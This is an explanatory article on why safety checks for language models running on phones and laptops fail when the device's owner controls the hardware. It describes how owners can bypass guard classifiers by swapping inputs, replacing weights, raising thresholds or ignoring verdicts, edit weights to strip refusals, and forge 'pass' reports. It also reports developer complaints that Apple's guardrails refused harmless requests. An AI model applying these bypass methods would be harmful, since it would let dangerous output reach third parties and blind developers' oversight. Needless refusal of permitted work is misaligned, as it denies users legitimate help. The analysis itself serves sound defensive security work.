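# Why safety checks running on user-controlled hardware cannot be fully trusted

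## Local safety checks and who controls the device

A local check is a language model safety test that runs and produces its result on the user's own phone or laptop. Developers began to need such checks when models became small enough to answer questions without a network connection, because those conversations never pass through a company's server. The person a check applies to often controls the machine and can in principle change the program, the model or the result, which is an old problem in computer security.

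A chat app can answer questions and check its answers for safety on a phone in flight mode. A language model stored on the phone writes an answer to the owner's question, and a second, smaller model labels the question and answer together as safe or unsafe before the app displays the answer. If the label is "unsafe", the app shows a short apology instead. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a checking model of this kind from Meta, which was compressed to 440 megabytes and began to produce output within 2.5 seconds on an ordinary Motorola phone. A check can also run before the chat model. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) reports on a classifier with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), placed ahead of seven small chat models on Android phones. The classifier took about 135 milliseconds to decide whether a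 prompt should reach the chat model.

With a cloud assistant, the provider's machines do all of this work. The phone only sends the user's text and displays the reply. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes such a service, where a guard screens the prompt before the main model starts to process it. An owner who rewrites the app on the phone still receives only what the provider's computer sends. This is server-side enforcement, in which both the decision and what it guards stay on a machine the user does not control. On the phone in flight mode, by contrast, the finished answer is already in the phone's memory while the classifier checks it.

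Local and cloud models can look identical on the screen, and Apple's *Foundation Models*, a programming framework for app developers, gives access to both. There are good reasons to prefer a local model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list privacy, speed and offline use in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones. The privacy gain is clearest with agents that operate the phone for its owner. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *MobileGrail* that existing guards for such agents run in the cloud and expose every screen, including payments, messages and medical records, to a remote server.

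### Guard classifiers, trained refusals and adapters

The smaller model in the flight-mode example is a guard classifier, a separate and usually small model that does little besides label prompts and answers as allowed or not. The compressed Llama Guard can produce only 20 different tokens (words or pieces of words), including "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the hazard categories, while the model it derives from has a vocabulary of about 128,000. A guard need not share any weights with the chat model, so Nakka and colleagues could put one guard in front of seven different models.

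Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to produce text. The model can therefore refuse a request for a bomb recipe without a second model checking it. The strength of this behavior varies a good deal between models. When Nakka and colleagues switched their guard off, three of the seven phone models failed to refuse more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests. They connect this with quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a phone. However, models that had learned little refusal before quantization would produce the same figure.

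An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. A writing app might load one to make a general model imitate its owner's style. Adapters can also add safety behaviour. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) compares them with soft prompts, which are learned vectors that a developer places before the user's text, as ways to transfer a guard's judgement into the chat model. It reports that soft prompts balance safety and usefulness better. A guard and the model it monitors are therefore not always separate. LoRA-Guard, one of the systems that *Defensive M2S* (2026) reviews, shares knowledge between the guard and the chat model and so needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer extra parameters.

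### What it means to control a device

Root access is the power to read and change everything the device's operating system controls. An owner who has it can open any app's private storage and replace files there. Phones normally ship without it, but the owner of a personal laptop usually has something close to it from the start. Someone who wants to control only one app can do so with less than root access by repackaging it, which means altering a copy of the app and signing it with a new key. A-SIT Plus' *Threat Models and Risks*, a guide for developers of mobile services, lists both rooting and repackaging.

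Verified boot is a start-up process in which each layer of software checks the next before running it. Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes this chain, which runs from a starting point in the hardware through the bootloader to the system software. To check a small section of storage, the phone calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) and compares it with the expected value. If the two differ, Android does not load, according to Android Open Source Project. The chain does not cover an app that the owner installs later or the app's model files. It also does not cover physical interference. Fuchsia's *Verified Execution*, which documents a similar process in another Google operating system, assumes that the hardware is trustworthy.

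Protected hardware is a part of the chip that runs code and stores keys where the main operating system can't reach them. A phone can keep a payment key there, so that an app can request a signature without reading the key. One common form is the trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor. A developer can place all, part, or none of a model inside it.

Attestation is a signed statement from protected hardware about the state of a device or program. It is meant for a verifier outside the device, normally a server, which checks the statement before anyone grants anything based on it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the internet's main standards body, gives the example of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted model inside a device and releases the key only after the device has passed attestation. The manufacturer wants to protect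 the model from attackers who are "potentially the customer themselves". The document also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but a phone in flight mode cannot send that evidence to an outside verifier.

### The five parts of a check

"The check" sounds like one object, but a message passes through several, and a person can interfere with each of them separately.

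The check's input may be a prompt, an answer, both, or a picture of the screen, and it may omit relevant information. Zhang and colleagues note that a phone's limited resources force a guard to work with a short context, while the evidence that makes an action unsafe may have appeared many steps earlier. For example, when an agent is about to press "pay", an unauthorised payment looks harmless unless the guard still has a record of what the owner authorised.

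The weights turn this input, *x*, into a score, *s*(*x*), such as the probability that the text is harmful. A guard might give one question a score of 0.62.

Code then turns the score into a verdict, usually by blocking *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold, and allowing it otherwise. The question above is blocked at *t* = 0.5 and allowed at *t* = 0.7, although the weights are identical. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much the choice of rule can change a guard's results. Its guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The report gives an F1 score out of 100 for each mode, which combines how much of the harmful text the guard catches with how often its alarms are correct. For the smallest version, moving from strict to loose raised the score on one set of English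 prompts from 65.1 to 77.7 and lowered it on another from 90.8 to 76.9.

The gate is the part of the app that acts on the verdict by withholding the answer, showing the apology or stopping the agent's tap. Nakka and colleagues built a switch into their test app so that they could collect answers with and without the guard, and the classifier was the same in both conditions. In Apple's framework, the app developer is partly responsible for the gate. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that the app receives an error after a block and its developer chooses what to show. Training data often fails to separate the verdict from the gate. Zhang and colleagues object that existing labels use the one word "unsafe" for perceived risk, a violation that has already happened and the decision to intervene.

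The last step, if there is one, is a report to the developer, such as a count of blocked prompts that the app uploads when the phone is next online. Many local checks can work without this report, and there is good reason to omit it from a guard built for offline privacy.

Trained refusals only partly fit this scheme. They involve an input and weights but have no separate threshold or gate, because the refusal is the text the model produces.

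### The people a check may face

How much any of this matters depends on who is holding the phone.

| Person | Power over the device | Attitude to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative owner | Full, but has no wish to use it | Wants the check to work |
| Child or employee on a managed device | Limited; a parent or an IT department holds the administrator rights | May want to get around it |
| Casual owner | Can follow published instructions | Wants it gone, if that is easy |
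| Skilled owner | Can examine and alter software independently | Will spend time on removing it |
| Outsider | None to begin with | Wants it to fail on someone else's device |

A managed device is controlled by someone other than the person who holds it. An employee carries the laptop home every night, but the company decides which programs run on it. Birkholz and colleagues describe network operators who want similar control remotely, with full access only for devices that report an acceptable state.

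The line between casual and skilled owners is less clear than the table suggests. A-SIT Plus describes the everyday attacker as an opportunist who applies whatever guide or exploit is currently popular. Someone skilled had to work out the method, but once it is published, a casual owner can suddenly do much more without becoming more skilled. Skilled attackers can also work at scale, and the same page describes operators who run thousands of virtual phones at once.

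Researchers in software protection call the skilled owner of a device the "man at the end". *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2020) defines this attacker as someone with full control of the system, who can inspect and alter both the stored program and its internal state as it runs. They can also disable security features of the operating system. In most other security problems, the attacker starts with far less control, perhaps only remote access to a web page, and often does not own the machine.

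Outsiders start with less control over the device than its owner has. One might publish a corrupted chat model for people to download, which is the attack Nakka and colleagues considered. Another might distribute an altered app, but A-SIT Plus notes that this attacker cannot modify the operating system on the victims' phones. A well-funded outsider with physical access to the phone can do more.

Ownership of the device also affects which attacks are realistic. Huang and colleagues consider it practical to observe a model while it runs on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on someone else's. They treat an attacker's control over a model's inputs as a strong assumption because the user normally controls them. When a safety check is meant to restrain the user, that assumption is easily met because the attacker is the user.

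### Protecting the user and restraining the user

A safety check that stops a phone agent from sending money to a fraudster protects the phone's owner. Another check on the same phone might stop the owner from obtaining instructions for a weapon, which protects people who may never use the device. The code can be the same in both cases, but the person who controls the phone may want to override the second check.

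Many real checks protect both the user and other people. The Qwen team's guard covers suicide and self-harm, where the person asking is often the one most at risk. It also covers violence, leaked personal data and copyright, where the injured party is usually someone else. Who needs protection can also change during use. In the scenario that Nakka and colleagues describe, a user innocently downloads a tampered model, notices that it hardly refuses anything, and gradually starts making more harmful requests. Their guard at first protects the user from the tampered model, but later it protects other people from the user.

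Removing safety checks also has different consequences for a model than for a banking or identity app. A model that can write malware or a targeted threat can harm other people, because the user can take the text off the phone and use it against them. A-SIT Plus argues that someone who alters an app on their own phone does not endanger other users, provided that the person can reach only their own data. This is a fair argument about banking and identity apps, because their sensitive records sit on a server.

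Nakka and colleagues report that their guard sorted 94% of prompts correctly, but they measured an intact guard in an intact app. That score does not show which properties of a check survive when the person it restrains controls the machine. At least five properties are at stake: the check runs at all; it sees the real input; it uses the developer's weights, code and threshold; a "block" verdict withholds the answer; and somebody outside the device can find out if any of this has changed. Which properties survive may differ for each person in the table. Researchers in this field usually measure how well a protection survives by the time or money needed to defeat it. Canavese and colleagues describe software protections as means to delay attacks and make them expensive, and do not claim that these protections stop attacks completely.

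## The safety checks that phones and laptops run today

Apple, Google and Microsoft each supply a language model with their operating systems and put safety checks around it, so app developers don't have to write their own checks. Researchers have built other safety checks for phones, mostly to reduce the computing resources needed to run a second model beside the chat model.

### Apple's guardrails

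Apple (2025) opened the language model behind its Apple Intelligence features to other developers through the Foundation Models framework. The model has about 3 billion parameters, most of them compressed to 2 bits each, so the weights should fit in just under a gigabyte. Apple suggests it for summaries, rewriting and short dialogue, and did not design it as a general-knowledge chatbot.

Suppose a diary app uses this model and its user types "today was rough". The app sends that sentence along with the developer's own instructions, such as to ask gentle questions about the day. A guardrail, Apple's term for its guard classifiers, screens both first. If they pass, the model writes a reply and a guardrail screens that too. The app then receives either the reply or an error. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that the second screening catches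 harmful output even when someone has worded a prompt to get past the first.

Besides adding the guardrails, Apple trained the model itself to refuse some requests. Apple also trained it to follow the developer's instructions over the user's prompts, and encourages developers to put safety rules in those instructions. The same engineer warns that such rules are "not bulletproof".

Most of this check seems to run outside the app. The blog post *guardrail error xcode 26* (2025) reproduces an error message that names SensitiveContentAnalysisML, a component of Apple's software, as the source of a block. Apple also describes a background process in the operating system that controls how the model produces structured output. Altering only the diary app would therefore probably not change the classifier's weights. However, the app still supplies the input and determines what its user sees after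 a block.

### The permissive setting

Developers complained early on that the guardrails blocked harmless text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer building a news reader found that the guardrails blocked many mainstream political articles. Another developer testing a camping assistant had more than half of the prompts blocked, including questions about purifying water. In one test version of the system, the guardrails blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. People usually post in such threads when something has broken, so these reports can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

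An Apple employee replied that, as a workaround, developers can choose a permissive setting that turns the guardrails off for tasks like summarising a news article. The employee warned that the model would still refuse some requests because it was trained to, and other developers found the same. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a developer describes refusals to summarise political stories and rumours about Apple.

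The permissive setting applies only to plain text. When Apple's framework makes the model fill in a fixed data structure, such as a card with a person's name and date of birth, the default guardrails still apply. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes this problem in an app about snooker, a sport whose best-known players include Judd Trump. A question about him failed under the default guardrails and worked under the permissive setting, but it failed again when the developer asked for a structured answer.

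The developer makes this choice in the app's code, so two apps on one phone can use the same model with different amounts of screening. Apple's software scores the text, but the app's code helps determine whether a score can lead to a block.

### What changed in 2026

Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists two large changes in 2026. In February, iOS 26.4 brought a new version of the model and guardrails adjusted to block harmless content less often. In June, Apple announced another new model for iOS 27 and its other 2026 systems. The model changes when a person updates the device, and Apple tells developers to retest their prompts each time.

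The iOS 27 generation includes two on-device models. According to Apple, the standard one still has 3 billion parameters and the larger one has 20 billion. The larger model runs only on Apple's most capable devices, which keep the full model in flash storage and use 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages and has native speakers refine its adversarial testing.

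These updates can change a check without any change to the app. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. The developer learned of the problem from customers. Trained refusals can change in the same way. On Apple's forum, the developer of a journaling app reported that the iOS 27 test version refused legitimate prompts, while the same app worked on iOS 26.

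Since June 2026, developers have also been able to use other companies' models through Apple's framework, either on the device or on a server. Apple documents the guardrails as a feature of its own system model, so an app that uses a different model may have no guard classifier if its developer does not add one. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes this as a general effect of local deployment, which moves responsibility for safety from the model's provider to the developer who installs it.

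### Google's and Microsoft's checks

Google's SafetyCore is an Android system component that classifies content on the phone when an app requests it. Google Messages uses it for sensitive content warnings. If the classifier labels an incoming picture as likely nudity, Messages blurs the picture and lets the recipient decide whether to view it. Adults have to turn the feature on, but it is on by default for users under 18. Google receives neither the picture nor the label. SafetyCore has the same parts as the checks that screen language models, although it does not screen one here.

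Nakka and colleagues note that Google's small language model, Gemini Nano, has been available on its phones since the Pixel 8 Pro. Android runs the model in a shared system service called AICore, which filters both the prompt and the answer before the app receives anything. Chrome also uses Gemini Nano to detect scams. If a user has chosen Chrome's stronger protection mode, the local model examines a suspicious web page and Chrome sends the resulting signals to Google's servers, which decide whether to show a warning.

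Microsoft's equivalent is Phi Silica, which rewrites and summarises text in Word and Outlook on some Windows 11 laptops. Windows screens prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can adjust how severe content must be before Windows blocks it, so the app partly controls the threshold *t*, much as it does with Apple's permissive setting.

### The cost of a second model

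Running a guard as large as the chat model roughly doubles the computation and memory required. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, a team at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, measured this for a Llama 3 chat model with 1 billion parameters and a guard of similar size. The chat model alone needed 2.1 billion arithmetic operations per token. Adding the guard raised this to 4.6 billion and doubled the memory. The guard also delays the response, because in this design the user sees nothing until the guard has checked the finished answer.

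A guard uses less memory and computation if it is much smaller and checks only the prompt. Nakka and colleagues built such a guard, a 15-million-parameter classifier less than a hundredth the size of the server-based guards they compared it with. They tested it on 50 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and 120 from the Behaviors collection, both in plain wording and inside two kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to trick a model out of refusing). On average, the guard removed at least 87% of the unsafe responses that seven chat models gave without it. Only one of the larger guards, Google's ShieldGemma, classified the prompts more accurately overall.

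However, both collections contain only harmful instructions. A guard that blocked every prompt would score 100% on them, so the 94% filtering accuracy is only the share of harmful prompts caught. The team's own data set gives better evidence on false alarms because it also includes harmless prompts. The classifier mislabeled fewer than 3% of the examples in each class of that set. A check on the prompt alone also can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

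*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several even cheaper classifiers that rely mainly on how often words and groups of characters appear. When the test attacks came from the same sources as the training data, the best classifier came within one point of a 2-billion-parameter guard's F1 score, at about a fifth of the cost. On attacks from five unfamiliar sources, all of them scored below 0.43 out of 1. They labelled 72% of those attacks as harmless with high confidence, so the usual remedy of sending only doubtful cases to a larger model would miss them. These tests concerned servers, but a phone developer with little memory to spare has even more reason to choose such a classifier.

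### Moving the guard's judgement into the chat model

The Qualcomm team's answer to the cost is to remove the second model after training. The team starts with a complete two-model system. For a prompt *x*, the chat model writes a draft *y* and the guard judges it. The system returns *y* if the guard finds it safe and a fixed apology if not. The probability of a response *r* is therefore

*p*(*r* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*) [ *p*(safe | *x*, *y*) · 1(*r* = *y*) + *p*(unsafe | *x*, *y*) · 1(*r* = apology) ],

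where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the guard would reject nine out of ten drafts for some prompt, the system apologises nine times out of ten.

The team then trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors so that the chat model alone gives responses with probabilities *q*(*r* | *x*) close to *p*. The training reduces the total variation distance between *p* and *q*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all possible responses. The distance is 0 when they match exactly and 1 when they have no response in common. For any way of scoring responses between −1 and 1, the average scores of the two systems differ by at most twice this distance, or at most 0.1 when the distance is 0.05.

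This guarantee is useful but limited. It compares the new model with the old system, so a soft prompt that copies the guard perfectly also copies its mistakes. The distance may also be larger for prompts that look nothing like the training data.

The main test used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful and adversarial prompts, with a larger version of Llama Guard as the judge. The 1-billion-parameter chat model gave safe responses 71% of the time on its own and 99% of the time with the separate guard. On two larger chat models, from the Gemma and Llama families, the soft prompt improved safety by 20% over the unprotected model, while adding less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation. On a separate set of jailbreaks, the gain was a little over 5%. The judge belongs to the same family as the guard that supplied the training signal, so the two may make the same errors, which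 these scores would not reveal.

The method made the model somewhat less useful. On a phone with a recent Qualcomm chip, the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed fully fell from 58.4% to 53.5%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 48.5%. The method also removes the separate verdict and gate, because the apology is now text that the chat model produces.

### A guard for phone agents

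Zhang and colleagues built a guard with about 2 billion parameters for agents that tap through apps. The guard keeps a short running record of what the owner authorised and what the agent has completed. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a friend whose number is in a chat. The agent reads the number at step two but selects a different recipient at step six. By then, the guard's short history no longer includes the screen from step two, but the record still contains the number, so the guard can detect the mismatch.

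The guard relies heavily on the record to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. One test used 35 pairs of identical actions in which the owner had authorised one and not the other. The full guard handled both actions correctly in 22 pairs. Without the part of the record that covers authorisation, it did so in only seven.

The main test set, MobileVeto, has 210 action sequences that end in a violation, each paired with a harmless version. The guard stopped 76.2% of the violations, compared with 64.5% for the same base model with detailed instructions but no extra training. It stepped in too early in 5.2% of cases, compared with 58.6% for the base model. It also interrupted 15.7% of the harmless sequences at least once.

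In a second test, the guard supervised an agent through 110 tasks from GhostEI-Bench, which uses hostile on-screen content to mislead the agent. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack that the guard interrupts as partly successful.

The version that ran fastest on a phone used 4-bit weights and shorter reasoning. It was slightly weaker, stopping 71.4% of violations, and took a median of 4.7 seconds per action and 3.67 gibibytes of memory. A task with 20 actions would take about a minute and a half longer. Google's cloud model Gemini 3.8 Flash took 5.1 seconds and stopped 95.5%, but using it required sending every screen to the cloud.

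### Where the parts of each check sit

| Check | Input | Weights | Verdict | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's guardrails | App supplies the text | Operating system | Operating system, with a permissive option in the app | Operating system blocks; app informs the user |
| SafetyCore in Google Messages | App supplies the image | System component | System component | App blurs the image |
| Gemini Nano on Android | App supplies the text | System service | System service | System service |
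| Chrome's scam check | Browser supplies the page | Browser, for the local analysis | Google's server | Browser shows the warning |
| Phi Silica on Windows | App supplies the text | Operating system | Operating system, with thresholds the app can adjust | Operating system |
| Nakka and colleagues' guard | App | App | App | App |
| Qualcomm's soft prompt | Program running the chat model | Stored with the chat model | None separate | None separate |
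| Zhang and colleagues' guard | Program running the agent | Local program beside the agent | Same local program | Program running the agent |

Chrome's scam check is the only one in the table that must contact a server before it can act. The others can block something without sending any report from the device. Apple collects reports of wrong blocks by asking developers to send them.

### What the published tests measure

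Nearly all of these tests give difficult material to an unaltered system. AdvBench and HarmBench vary the prompt, and GhostEI-Bench varies what appears on the screen. Apple says it uses human evaluation, automatic grading and adversarial testing on its models and features. Its announcement of the 2026 models reports how often people preferred the new models' answers, but gives no error rate for the guardrails.

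Two of the studies come closer to addressing an altered system. Nakka and colleagues designed their guard for a phone whose chat model someone has tampered with, but they assume that the guard itself is genuine. Zhou and colleagues cut connections inside their own safety system, which checks a request on arrival, gathers evidence for the answer and then decides whether to release it. When the final decision no longer received the evidence, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, even though every component still worked. The researchers made this cut to study the design, and an owner trying to get a particular answer would choose more carefully what to cut.

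These papers also report results without the guard, which show roughly what an owner would get by removing it. For Qualcomm's smallest Llama model, the share of safe responses would fall from 99% to 71%. The tests did not measure how much time and skill an owner would need to remove the guard.

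## How control of the device defeats each part of a check

An owner can get an answer that a local check blocks by changing any one of the input, the weights, the threshold or the gate. A forged report can then hide the change from the developer. In the earlier example, a guard classifier scored a question at 0.62 and blocked it because the threshold was 0.5. The owner has full control of the phone and wants the chat model's answer.

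### Changing one part at a time

The guard scores whatever text the app passes to it. An owner who controls the app can make it pass a harmless sentence to the guard and the real question to the chat model. The guard then scores the wrong text accurately, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem. This substitution is harder when the guard and the model are both part of the operating system, as Apple's are, because the app supplies one text for both. The owner would then probably need to control the operating system as well as the app.

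Phones also prepare an input before a model receives it, for example by resizing a picture. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers altered this step in Android apps, which worsened the models' results without changing the models themselves. An owner can also leave the software alone and alter the picture or text being checked, which takes less guesswork if the owner has a copy of the classifier to test against. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied Google's image classifier from a phone and produced altered pictures that it misclassified. Text is harder to attack in this way because a word can't be changed by tiny amounts as a pixel's colour can.

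The guard's weights are a file on the phone. The owner can replace it with a file that gives every text a low score, so that the question scores 0.03 instead of 0.62. The app still runs a guard and receives verdicts from it. Huang and colleagues also review research in which changes to selected weights altered a phone model's behaviour while its results on ordinary inputs stayed much the same. A developer who tried such a guard on a few everyday prompts might not notice the change. Finding the right weights is difficult, but an owner who only wants to disable the guard needs that precision only if somebody else is going to inspect the file.

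The owner can also raise the threshold. Any value above 0.62 lets this question through, and any value above 1 lets everything through, because the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. A better classifier that scored the question at 0.99 would fail in the same way.

An owner can also leave all of this unchanged and ignore the result. In an app that checks finished answers, the gate is only an instruction to show an apology instead of the answer already in memory. If the owner changes that instruction, the app displays the answer even though the guard still receives the real text, scores it with the developer's weights and correctly returns "block".

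A forged report can mislead the developer, although it does not itself produce a blocked answer. For example, an app that has blocked nothing can upload a plausible count of blocked prompts. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake of letting a server depend on a check that the user's program performs. In one of its examples, a program logs a user in and then sends the server a new address for that user. The server handles the two commands separately and does not check that the log-in succeeded before changing the address. Someone who removes the log-in step from the program can therefore change the address without logging in.

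MITRE recommends that the server repeat every check the program makes. If the server receives a request that the program should have rejected, this suggests that someone has altered the program. An app that passes hard questions to a cloud model can screen them again on the server. But when the phone answers a question itself in flight mode, a server could repeat the check only after the owner has read the answer.

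### A second program to check the first

A developer might respond with a second program that compares the hash of the guard's file with the expected hash before each use. This catches a replaced guard as long as the second program is unmodified. But the second program runs on the same phone, so the owner can change it to accept the new hash or always report a match. The developer could add a third program to check the second, and so on, but nothing would check the last one. If the programs were arranged in a circle, with each checking the next, all of them would be checked. The owner would then have to change them all together, which is more work but still possible for someone who controls the phone.

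MMGuard, a research tool that Huang and colleagues review, builds a check of this kind into Android apps. The app compares its model's hash with the expected one at start-up and stops if the file has changed. The tool also disguises the weights, and only a key tied to the app restores them correctly. It worked on 37 of the 43 apps tested and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up. However, the comparison and the key both depend on code on the phone, and someone can take that code apart, repackage it or alter it while it runs.

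The chain of checks has to end at something the device's owner can't change. For this reason, verified boot starts from the hardware, and attestation ends at an outside verifier. Hidden code and self-checking programs can slow the owner down, but the owner can still change them.

### Separable checks

A check is separable if someone can remove it while the function it guards keeps working. A guard classifier is almost perfectly separable because the chat model does not use its verdict to write an answer. Without the guard, the model writes the same answer and the phone saves memory and time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can "trivially" disable external safeguards such as content filters. The maker of a closed app does not publish its model's weights, but they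 are still on the owner's phone.

Apps that ask for a fingerprint have a similar problem. NVISO's *A closer look at the security of React Native biometric libraries* (2021) contrasts an app that receives a yes or no from the phone with one that receives a key. The yes-or-no design is insecure because someone can change the answer to yes and the app will proceed. If a successful check instead returns a key that the app needs to decrypt its data, a forged yes leaves the data encrypted. OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0090*, a demonstration app for security testers, includes an example of the weaker design, in which the app releases a secret token based only on a positive fingerprint result.

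A guard could in principle work like the stronger design and release a key to the chat model's weights only after a "safe" verdict. But a thief doesn't have the owner's fingerprint, whereas the owner already has the files used to calculate the guard's verdict. The key would also have to be on the phone, and one harmless question would be enough to release it. The decrypted model could then answer any other question. Huang and colleagues identify the same limit in disguised models, which must take a working form whenever an authorised user runs them. A developer could answer some of these objections by keeping the key and the decrypted model inside protected hardware.

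An owner can also remove the soft prompts that the Qualcomm team trained, even though these produce no verdict for the owner to ignore. A program that omits the added vectors runs the original chat model. A safety adapter has the same weakness, because the base model works without it.

### Editing a trained refusal

Trained refusal is harder to remove because it is not stored in a separate file. The weights that produce refusals also produce emails and summaries, so deleting them would delete the assistant. The owner can still replace the model with one that rarely refuses, or edit the weights to remove most refusals while keeping most of the model's ability.

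Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how much ability models lose through such edits. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, a range that includes models small enough for a phone. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They excluded any edit that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Within that limit, at least one kind of tampering brought every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

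These results are worst cases. The team tried 40 configurations for each model and kind of tampering and kept the most harmful, so a single attempt would often achieve less. But an owner can try again, and once someone publishes an edited model, other people need only download it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, while independent tests show the best defences withstanding several hundred.

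Changing a small fraction of a model's weights can remove many of its refusals. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) changed 0.19% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model (about 13 million weights) and removed about half of its refusals, with little loss of general accuracy. They simulated the change on a single model from 2023 and counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a success, which could include useless answers.

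Refusal and ability are not completely independent, though. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose, some models scored as more harmful but may no longer have been capable enough to help anyone do harm. Removing a guard does not reduce the model's ability.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, one of the methods that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists for open-weight models. If a model never learned a dangerous fact, removing its refusals does not reveal it, and the owner would have to find the information elsewhere and add it. Filtering the data this way could help keep specialist knowledge about weapons out of a model, but it would do little to stop the model from writing a threatening letter, which takes only ordinary writing ability.

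### Two layers under one owner

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard and the model's trained refusal each miss 10% of bad requests. Of 1,000 such requests, the guard misses 100. If the model's mistakes are independent of the guard's, the model refuses 90 of those 100 and answers 10, so the two layers together miss 1%.

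The general rule is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(guard misses) × *P*(refusal fails | guard misses),

where the last term is the chance that the refusal fails on a request the guard has already missed. Independence means that this chance is still 10%. Even on an unaltered phone it may be higher, because a cleverly disguised request can fool both layers.

An owner with full control can switch off the guard and install an edited model. If the edit removes every refusal, both failure rates become 100% on that phone, and the model answers all 1,000 requests. The 1% figure no longer applies because the two failures have a common cause. If a casual owner removes only the guard, the model's training would still make it refuse most requests, and the owner would get 100 answers.

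A developer with many users can estimate the overall share of bad requests that its checks miss. Let *q* be the share of all bad requests that come from owners who have disabled every layer, and suppose that *n* independent layers each miss 10% of bad requests on all other phones. The overall share missed is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of bad requests from phones with every layer disabled (*q*) | Missed with two layers | Missed with three layers |
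|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

A third layer cuts misses by 90% if nobody tampers, but by less than a third if 2% of bad requests come from fully altered phones. No number of local layers can bring the overall miss rate below *q*, the share of bad requests that come from such phones. That share could be large even if only a few phones are altered, because the people who make the most bad requests also have the most reason to disable the layers. A layer on a server would still work for requests that pass through it.

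### A personal adapter that reports "pass"

Suppose a writing app trains an adapter overnight on the phone owner's messages. Hossain and colleagues note that training on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the developer has good reason to test each new adapter. The phone runs the adapted model on 200 harmful prompts, checks that it refuses at least 190, and sends the developer "196 of 200, pass".

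The owner of another phone has trained an adapter that makes the model refuse only 40 of the prompts, and has altered the app to send the same message. The server receives identical text from both phones, so any rule the developer applies to that text gives the same result for both.

The developer learns little about cheating from a message that reports a pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 phones send reports, 100 of them forge a pass, and 95% of the 9,900 honest phones have adapters that really pass. The developer receives 9,405 honest passes and 100 forged ones, so the chance that a given pass is forged is 1.05%, slightly higher than the 1% chance that any given phone is a forger. The test is still useful on the honest phones, where it finds 495 adapters that have weakened the model's refusals by accident.

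An altered app can also fake more detailed reports. If the developer asks for the text of all 200 answers, the app can collect refusals from the original model and send those. It can do the same with new prompts from the server. The developer could instead ask for the adapter and test it on the server. Nobody could forge that result, but the adapter may carry traces of the owner's private messages, and keeping those messages on the phone was a main reason to train the adapter there.

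The adapter in use may also differ from the one that passed the test, because the app can test one file and load another later. A hash in the report would identify the tested file, but neither the hash nor a file the owner uploads would show which file the app loads next.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to train one model across many devices, also assumes that a person with root access to a device can tamper with training there. One possible remedy it discusses is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the phone prove to the server that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. The server's test rejects the proof if the statement is false. Here, the statement could be that a particular program ran the model with an adapter that has a particular hash and counted 196 refusals.

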